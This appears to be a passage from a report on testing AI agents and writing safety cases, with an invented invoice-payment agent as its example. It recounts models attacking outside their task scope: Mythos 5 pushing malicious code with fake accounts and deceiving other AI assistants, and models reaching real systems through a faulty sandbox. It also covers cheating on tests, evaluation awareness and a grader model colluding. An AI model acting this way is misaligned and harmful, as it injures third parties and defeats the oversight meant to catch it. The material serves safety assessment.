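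Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This happened on only one of two problems; all 3,055 agents given the other problem followed the rules. The first 14 experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may be very different for other agents.

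Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. The invoice company could similarly keep a payment out of the agents' shared notes until the bank and the warehouse have confirmed it. Vaid has not tested whether deleting a bad example stops it from spreading.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

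In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and it tried to trick other AI coding assistants into taking unintended actions. No real-world harm resulted. AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains.

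During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this mistaken belief caused the attack. If so, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack.

A long-running agent regularly replaces its history with a summary, because the full record becomes too long for the model to process. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from there. Another AI model simulated the responses of the internet, so nothing the agent did could affect anyone. The results for Mythos 5 were:

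| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording in place of misleading words such as "persona" | It continued the attack |
| Up to 16 added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test | The attack rate did not change, and it attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications |
| The 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | It attacked in 3 of 25 runs |
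| A direct question about the attack instead of a chance to continue | With about four clarifications or more, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope |

An explicit prohibition greatly changed what the model did, but facts about the victim had no effect. With only 25 runs, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The rate might also be lower if the prohibition were in the system prompt, where developers normally put such rules.

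The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters to anyone who tests an agent by interviewing it. The invoice agent might correctly say that it should never pay a disputed invoice, then pay one to meet a deadline. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

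Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence for the model's motives is indirect, because it comes mainly from the model's answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

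### Whether other models would do the same

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to complete the task. They recorded how far each model went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
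|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not find a way to carry out the attack, so it might go further if the attack were easier or the model more capable. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs hit the length limit and ended early. A failure profile should therefore record attempts and near misses, and why each one stopped.

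### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results in two directions. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, because it expects no one to get hurt. If it also realises that its conduct is being tested, it may instead behave better.

Researchers look for evaluation awareness by reading the model's written reasoning or by asking it afterwards what the task was for. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's written reasoning raised the possibility of a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, the model identified that purpose 45% of the time. The first figure misses any recognition that the model did not write down, and the later question may have prompted a suspicion that the model did not have while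 it worked.

The models also varied widely in how often they wrote that the results from their tools were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Astra was correct, because another AI model was writing the results. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks were still outside the scope of its task.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

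Evaluation awareness can weaken a clean result. Suppose an agent completes 600 stress tests without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.5%. If the model recognised 450 of the 600 as tests, only the other 150 are good evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the limit rises to 2%. If it recognised all 600, the company would have almost no evidence of how the agent behaves in normal use.

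More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but realism is hard to achieve. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent confined to a test environment had worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite measures to prevent this. Suspicion also persisted in the replays of the July incident, even though they started from the record of a real run. Opus 5.5 never attacked in them, and its reasoning contained more signs than earlier models' that it suspected an alignment test.

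A model may treat a setting as simulated even when it is completely real. In July, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated while it was on the real internet. OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its models' internal work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

The invoice company can make its tests more realistic than most researchers can. It can use copies of past invoices, the same instructions and tools, and a dummy bank connection that returns the usual confirmations. It can also compare how the agent behaves in stress tests and in shadow mode, where the invoices are real. If the agent checks deliveries far more often in the stress tests, the company should suspect that the agent recognises them as tests.

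### Running the tests safely

In a stress test, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, so they must assume that they will succeed. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had internet access and no cybersecurity filters. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

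Testers should also confirm that the environment is as isolated as they believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Testers could detect such an error by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment before each test.

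Good records make it possible to find out later what happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

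The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends that testers limit the agent's permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, practise shutting the test down, and work out beforehand how the agent could misuse its tools. For the invoice agent, this would mean a mailbox that cannot send messages outside the company, a copy of the supplier register with invented bank details, and a payment tool that is not connected to the real bank.

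Isolation can make a test less realistic. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a completely simulated environment, where it could not harm anyone outside (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But this was also the model that most often identified its tool results as fake. The trade-off is milder for the invoice company, because it can imitate its own bank connection much more convincingly than AISI can imitate the whole internet.

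## Writing the safety case

The invoice company now has a proof about its enforcement layer, a limit on the agent's error rate, a record of failed attacks and a failure profile. It still has to explain why this evidence shows that the agent is safe enough to use, and a safety case is that explanation in writing. The company starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to give good reasons to think otherwise.

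### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into four parts. The objective is the outcome the developer must achieve, and the scope is the system and conditions the case covers. The evidence consists of test results, proofs and other records. The argument explains why that evidence shows that the system meets the objective. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a general-purpose model, which the table compares with one for the invoice agent (the company's figures are invented):

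| Part | General-purpose model | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A chance below 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more | An average of at most one payment a year to a wrong account |
| Scope | Open to anyone with a free account, until improvements to the model exceed a stated margin | A fixed version of the model, handling PDF invoices in English from registered suppliers |
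| Argument | The model is not capable of causing serious harm, even if it tries | The enforcement layer blocks some errors and a clerk catches most of the others |
| Evidence | Tests of dangerous abilities, expert opinion, red-team reports | The proof, test runs, attack tests and stress tests |

The objective has to be an outcome, because the company could follow a standard or use the latest testing methods and the agent could still lose money. A safety case differs from a folder of reports because it includes an argument. A report that 500 malicious emails failed is evidence, but the company must also explain why its testers were at least as good at attacking the agent as a real thief.

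The general-purpose sketch depends even more on argument. Nobody can run enough tests to observe a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. The tests show only that the model stayed below the ability levels that experts chose as red lines. Concluding that the risk is that low requires a judgement about how much damage people could do with a model below those lines. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient, but they wrote this judgement down, so critics can find and question it.

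### Goal Structuring Notation

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so safety engineers often draw them as diagrams. One common method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

A GSN diagram starts at the top with a goal, which is a claim in a rectangle. Below it, a parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the goal breaks down into smaller goals. The branches end in circles called solutions, which point to evidence. Other shapes hold the context of a claim and the assumptions behind it, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet.

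In GSN, a solution is a reference to data, such as "test report 14", and never a claim such as "the agent is accurate". Authors who follow this rule have to write the claim as a goal and explain how the report supports it. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the main alternative to GSN, has similar elements under different names.

### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sort safety arguments for advanced AI into four types:

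- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might cause the harm if left to itself, but measures around it, such as restricted permissions and monitoring, would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm in spite of those measures, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser judges the system to be safe, and the developers have good reason to trust the adviser at least as much as themselves.

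Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. Developers who rely on deference still need the other types, because they first have to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The template moves from risk models to proxy tasks to evaluation results. With an invented example, it might go like this:

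1. A risk model describes how someone could do harm with the AI system. For instance, a criminal with little training might use it to break into a hospital's network.
2. A proxy task stands in for an essential part of that attack, such as exploiting a known type of flaw on a practice network.
3. In an evaluation, testers give the system the task, with good tools and many attempts, and record how often it succeeds.

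If the system always fails, the developer can reason back up the list and conclude that the system cannot do an essential part of the attack, and so cannot give the criminal the help that the risk model describes. If the same is true of every risk model, the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

Each step needs its own defence. The list of risk models may be incomplete. The proxy task must be no harder than the real one, or failing it would prove little. The testers must also have brought out the system's full ability, since poor tools or deliberate underperformance would make it look weaker than it is. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template goes straight from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence rules one out.

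Inability arguments also stop holding as models become more capable. After Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during AISI's tests in July 2026, its developer could hardly argue that such a model is incapable of a cyberattack. The invoice company cannot argue inability either, because it built the agent to move money. The company's test runs support a modest trustworthiness argument that the agent could request a wrong payment but rarely does.

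### The invoice agent's case

The company has proved that every payment goes to the account on the register for the supplier named in the purchase order. The agent can still choose the wrong order, for example by confusing two suppliers with similar names, and the enforcement layer would let that payment through. Suppose the company has a clerk approve every payment to catch such mistakes. At 30 seconds each, 200,000 approvals a year would take almost 1,700 hours, about one full-time job.

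Written as text, the part of the GSN diagram that deals with accidental payments to wrong accounts might look like this (the figures are invented):

- **Goal 1:** Accidental payments to a wrong account average at most one a year.
  - *Context:* 200,000 invoices a year, all within the operating conditions.
  - *Strategy:* Treat accounts missing from the register separately from accounts on it.
  - **Goal 2:** No payment goes to an account missing from the register.
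    - *Solution:* The proof about the enforcement layer.
    - *Assumption:* The layer is the only route to the bank.
  - **Goal 3:** Payments to another supplier's registered account average at most one a year.
    - *Strategy:* Multiply the agent's error rate by the share of errors that the clerk misses.
    - *Assumption:* The clerk catches the agent's own errors as reliably as planted ones.
    - **Goal 4:** The agent requests a wrong payment for at most 3 in 10,000 invoices.
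      - *Solution:* The record of 10,000 clean test runs.
    - **Goal 5:** The clerk misses at most 1 in 100 wrong payments.
      - *Solution:* The record of 300 planted wrong payments, all of which the clerk caught.

Both rates come from the 3/*n* rule. The clerk lets the company meet its target with far fewer tests than the 600,000 clean runs the agent alone would need.

The rest of the case covers attacks, false entries in the register and the conditions in the failure profile:

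| Claim | Evidence | What the argument must establish |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's emails do not get the agent to send out suppliers' bank details | The email tool's list of permitted addresses, and 500 failed attacks | The testers were at least as skilled as the thieves in the threat model |
| New accounts on the register belong to the suppliers | Records of confirmation calls | The clerks phone a number already on file and recognise an impostor |
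| A late bank confirmation does not lead to a double payment | The payment tool's check for repeated reference numbers, and 200 repeated stress tests | The simulated delays resemble the bank's |
| A tight deadline does not lead to payment for missing goods | A new rule that the layer blocks payments without a delivery record, and repeated stress tests | The warehouse's records are accurate |

The agent failed some of the original stress tests, so they could not support the last two claims, and the company had to change the system and test it again. Even 200 clean runs leave an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. At that rate, 200 late confirmations a year would lead to about three double payments. A proof that the payment tool never accepts the same reference number twice would make the argument much stronger. The tests would then mainly check that the agent doesn't give one invoice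 two reference numbers.

### Where the argument assumes independence

Goal 3 depends on this calculation:

200,000 × 3/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.6 wrong payments a year.

That is within the target of one. But the chance that both safeguards fail is the chance that the agent makes an error multiplied by the chance that the clerk misses *that* error. The calculation uses the company's measurement of how often the clerk misses a planted error, so it assumes that the agent and the clerk fail independently, which is the assumption under Goal 3.

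There are good reasons to doubt it. Someone who plants errors may choose obvious ones, such as a payment to a supplier in an unrelated business. The agent's own errors are more likely to involve names that a tired clerk would also confuse. A forged invoice that deceives the agent may deceive the clerk in the same way. If the clerk misses one in 10 of the errors that get past the agent, the result is

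200,000 × 3/10,000 × 1/10 = 6 wrong payments a year,

ten times as many, although every test result is unchanged.

The truth may lie in between, with some of the agent's errors easy for the clerk to spot and others not:

| Share of the agent's errors that are also hard for the clerk | Wrong payments a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| 7% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| All | 6.0 |

So the company misses its target if much more than 7% of the errors are hard for both. It can't measure that share from its clean test runs because they contain no errors, so it also has no genuine examples to show the clerk. It could collect some from an earlier, less accurate version of the agent and plant those. It should plant them rarely and during normal work. If the agent requests 60 wrong payments a year, the clerk sees one in every 3,333 payments and may stop looking carefully, but a clerk who knows about a test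 will stay alert.

The company can also redesign the approval step to make the assumption more plausible. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't tell whether the agent misread the invoice. Showing the clerk the original invoice would fix that, but it wouldn't help against a forgery. To detect a forged invoice, the clerk needs information from a source the forger can't tamper with, such as the warehouse's delivery record.

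### Expressing confidence in the case

Even a careful argument may contain a mistake, so Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim and in the conclusion. Developers can do this in words. GSN has a symbol for this, the assurance claim point, which links part of the diagram to a separate explanation of why the reader should believe it. At Goal 5, for example, the company could explain who chose the planted errors and whether the clerk knew about them.

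Numbers are more convenient for a manager making a decision. If the company treats each of its two limits as 95% likely to hold, the chance that both hold is at least 90%. But with ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true falls to about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. The calculation also covers only the claims that someone wrote down, so a hazard that nobody thought of does not lower the figure.

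Several researchers have proposed more elaborate formulas. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed these formulas in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* and found that they could produce implausible results. The inventors had usually supported their methods with a single example that gave a sensible result. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in the inability argument for cyberattacks. They found that this was difficult but could improve the case, probably because anyone choosing between 80% and 95% has to say what they doubt.

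Small doubts can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose the company is 95% sure that the clerk works as well as the case claims, and in the remaining 5% of possibilities the clerk approves everything without looking. The expected number of wrong payments is then

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 60 ≈ 3.6 a year.

Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To bring the average down to one, the company would have to be more than 99% sure of the clerk's attention, and it is hard to see what could justify such precision. The calculation still helps the company decide where to focus its effort. Another 10,000 clean runs would halve the agent's limit and all these figures with it, but planting errors for a few weeks would test the clerk's attention, and doubt about that accounts for most of the average.

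### The York critique

Some AI researchers object to safety cases as such. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York support safety cases but think much of the work on advanced AI has borrowed the name without the method. Advocates of this work cite the record of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but that record is no reason to expect success with AI if developers leave out the practices behind it.

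Feakins and colleagues find that the most neglected practice is using the safety case throughout a system's life. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing serious. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but only as one step among many. An aircraft is safe to fly because its designers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and the safety case records those decisions and the reasons for them.

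In a through-life case, engineers identify the hazards before they build anything. They remove each hazard if they can, and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. They then document the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it. British safety regulation requires that person to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop when a further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a second approving clerk would cost the invoice company $60,000 a year, and each wrong payment loses $20,000. If the company expects 0.6 wrong payments a year, the clerk could prevent at most $12,000 in expected annual losses. The company could reasonably decline to hire the clerk, provided that it trusts its estimate of wrong payments.

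Starting early would help the company most with the assumption about the clerk. If it drew the argument while the approval screen was still a sketch, showing the clerk the delivery record would take almost no extra work. Once the screen is finished and managers have set a launch date, whoever writes the case is under pressure to argue that the agent's summary is good enough. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only confirm a decision already made. They accept that researchers working on advanced AI do not intend this and use rigorous evaluation methods.

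To show the alternative, they outline a GSN case for a general-purpose model. It deals with two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the case covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In their weapons example, developers cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so the developers also train the model to reason about its safety rules. Training on human feedback may also make the model more likely to flatter users, and someone has to decide whether to accept that. The outline takes its evidence from published studies of various models and leaves parts undeveloped. It illustrates a through-life argument but can't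 establish that such an argument would make a model safer.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because engineers can calculate fairly well how a thicker blade will affect an engine, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. The safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than the case for an engine does. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries, including formal methods, to be hard to apply to large neural networks.

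Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about the divisions between stages. A 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues at AISI, also called *Safety Cases*, does discuss earlier stages of development, but it suggests separate cases for parts of the process, such as one for pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next, so nobody can judge them in isolation. They also read the AISI paper as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that if a powerful model is hard to understand, its safety depends more on the people who build and run it.

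The invoice company cannot follow all of this advice, because it had no part in training the model it rents. Its through-life case can begin with the choice of model and the design of the agent's permissions. For anything earlier, it must ask the developer for evidence or write down an assumption.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Developers can start sooner. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Anthropic publishes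 a different kind of document, called a risk report.

A Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. The documentation has to cover three kinds of technical safeguard:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI calls for |
|---|---|
| Training | People and programs review the training data. AI agents find and repair flawed tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Researchers track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. |
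| Containment | Several layers of security surround the model, and red-teamers keep attacking them. The developer keeps records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. |

Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes up the findings in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI plans to pause all affected runs.

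These guidelines meet much of the York standard. The argument comes before the training it is meant to justify, so it can influence the design. If a team finds a task the model could pass by cheating, it can fix the task before the model learns to cheat. According to Bu, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. This role is close to that of the named person who accepts the remaining risk in other industries. The plan to pause affected runs allows for the possibility that a safety case stops being true.

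But they cover only part of a model's life. Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, and Feakins and colleagues would want the case to include the choice of pretraining data and even the decision to develop a new kind of model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for later stages, during research, internal use and public release. If the company makes separate safety arguments for training and release, the York objection to divided cases will apply. For example, a model that still cheats occasionally after training may need closer monitoring once customers use it, and the people responsible for its release can provide that only if they know about the cheating.

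The guidelines are also new. Bu reports that OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them within weeks. An auditor could check some of them from records alone, by listing the priority alerts that nobody acknowledged in time and seeing whether each run stopped. But the auditor would have to examine the argument to judge whether the safety case for a run was good.

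## Reviewing the safety case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system deployed, so someone else has to look for weaknesses in the case. For the invoice agent, that could be an outside auditor or a colleague who didn't help build it. A long, tidy case can still be wrong, so the reviewer has to do more than read it and find it convincing.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

In September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that contractors had produced a lot of paperwork calling the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks. He also criticised obscure language, a lack of input from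 the people who operated the aircraft, audits that checked only the process, and "prior assumptions of safety".

People readily assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. An analyst who believes an aircraft is safe will tend to rate a hazard as unlikely when there is little evidence, instead of inspecting the fuel pipes. That rating then goes into the safety case as evidence for the belief that produced it. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

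Long documents make such errors harder to find. Safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to the Hazards Forum, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. According to the invoice company's case, clerks confirm a new bank account by phoning a number already on file. If the clerks never read the case, perhaps nobody will notice that on busy days they phone the number in the email instead.

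### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer first checks the scope by comparing the system described in the safety case with the one the company is about to run. The model version, tools, permissions and types of invoice should all match. If the company connected a spreadsheet reader last month, its tests on PDF invoices do not cover the new tool.

The reviewer then traces each claim back to the original records. The invoice case states that a clerk caught all 300 planted errors, so the reviewer asks for the list of payments and the clerk's decision on each. Suppose 12 have no recorded decision because the clerk was on leave, and the summary's author counted them as caught. The records then support only 288 catches, though the clerk may have caught the other 12 errors.

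Next, the reviewer writes defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. "The tests may be unrealistic" is too vague to investigate, but these invented examples are not:

| Claim | Defeater | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an account missing from the register | The finance office has an emergency payment form that bypasses the enforcement layer, and the agent can open it | List every route to the bank and try each one with the agent's permissions |
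| The clerk misses at most 1 in 100 wrong payments | All the planted errors fell in a quiet week | Plant more at the end of the month |
| New accounts belong to the suppliers | A thief changed the phone number on file before changing the account | Check whether an email alone can change a phone number |
| An outsider cannot get the agent to send out bank details | The testers attacked a copy with an older email tool | Repeat the attacks on the current version |

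The company can answer a defeater with new evidence or change the system so that the defeater no longer applies. It can also narrow the claim, for example by keeping the agent switched off at the end of the month. If it does none of these, the defeater stays in the case as an open doubt, and whoever approves the agent should see it.

The reviewer should also ask what result would have changed the conclusion. With no misses in 300 in the clerk's test, the safety case allows for 0.6 wrong payments a year. One miss would have raised that to about 0.95, still within the target of one, and two would have raised it to about 1.3, above the target. If the managers say they would have launched the agent even after two misses, the test did not influence their decision. If they cannot name any result that would have stopped them, the case has the same fault as the Nimrod safety case.

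Finally, the reviewer looks for shared causes of failure by listing what each safeguard and each piece of evidence depends on. The enforcement layer, the clerk's approval screen and the answer key for the tests might all use the same purchase order database. If an order names the wrong supplier, all three will treat a payment to that supplier as correct, so one bad record can defeat three checks that appear to be independent.

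### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The main test of this kind of review in AI began in 2025, when Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review a pilot risk report. Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases because each breaks an overall conclusion about risk into smaller claims and cites evidence for them. METR assesses whether Anthropic presents enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and states whether METR agrees with each claim.

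The pilot concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers tested the assumptions behind this argument. They sent Anthropic a checklist of these assumptions, one of which was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning, where monitors would otherwise find them.

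Anthropic at first replied that training had put only negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published its review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR agreed that the risk was low, but asked Anthropic to make clear which evidence, if different, would have changed the conclusion.

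The next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the overall conclusion but found several of the claims under it weak:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of their own | Significant issues | Mostly |
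| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited ability to reason secretly and plan ahead makes ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |
| **Overall:** the risk of a catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Yes |

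METR accepted that the tests had found nothing but was not convinced that they would have found a problem if there were one. Its main disagreement was about evaluation awareness. Many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR expected the model to be able to recognise them as tests. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it affected the model's behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the tests missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's report relied on these tests in its arguments about three of the eight routes to catastrophe, so doubts about the tests weakened all three arguments.

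METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that improved tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended stricter tests of the model's abilities.

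The argument about sabotage at other AI companies depended on no other major developer using Claude at scale, and METR wanted Anthropic to list that as an assumption. METR also objected to Anthropic's use of an older Claude model to grade some of the tests. It recommended using several different language models for important reviews, along with human checks, in case one model missed a problem or colluded with the model under review.

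METR was more critical in another review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. It again relied on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

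METR judged the evidence in the section inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field.

These reviews corrected a factual error about training, led Anthropic to revise its reports, and gave the public a list of the weak points. But METR agreed with the overall conclusion every time, so the reviews do not show what would happen if METR told a developer that a model was too dangerous to use. They also cannot show how many flaws METR missed. One way to measure that would be to give reviewers a safety case with a deliberate error, as the invoice company does with its clerk.

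The safety margin may be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Deployment experience as evidence

METR also said that it would have been less confident in its assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use is reasonable evidence because it includes tasks and users that no tester thought of. It is strongest as evidence of what a model can do. If Opus 4.6 could have automated a field of research, one of its many users would probably have noticed and announced it.

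The first few weeks of use provide weaker evidence about hidden goals. A model that concealed its goals during tests would have the same reason to conceal them in use, and a flaw it planted in software might not be discovered for months. A rare event may also not occur within a few weeks. The invoice agent would handle about 17,000 invoices in its first month. If the company found no wrong payments, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on their rate at about 180 per million, which is 36 times the company's target.

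Deployment experience also comes too late to justify the decision to deploy. If a case becomes convincing only after a month of safe use, the company took an unsupported risk during that month, even though it turned out well. The reviewer should therefore separate the evidence available at launch from what came later. People also put too much trust in the Nimrod's record, which was far longer than any AI model's.

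### Greenblatt's objections

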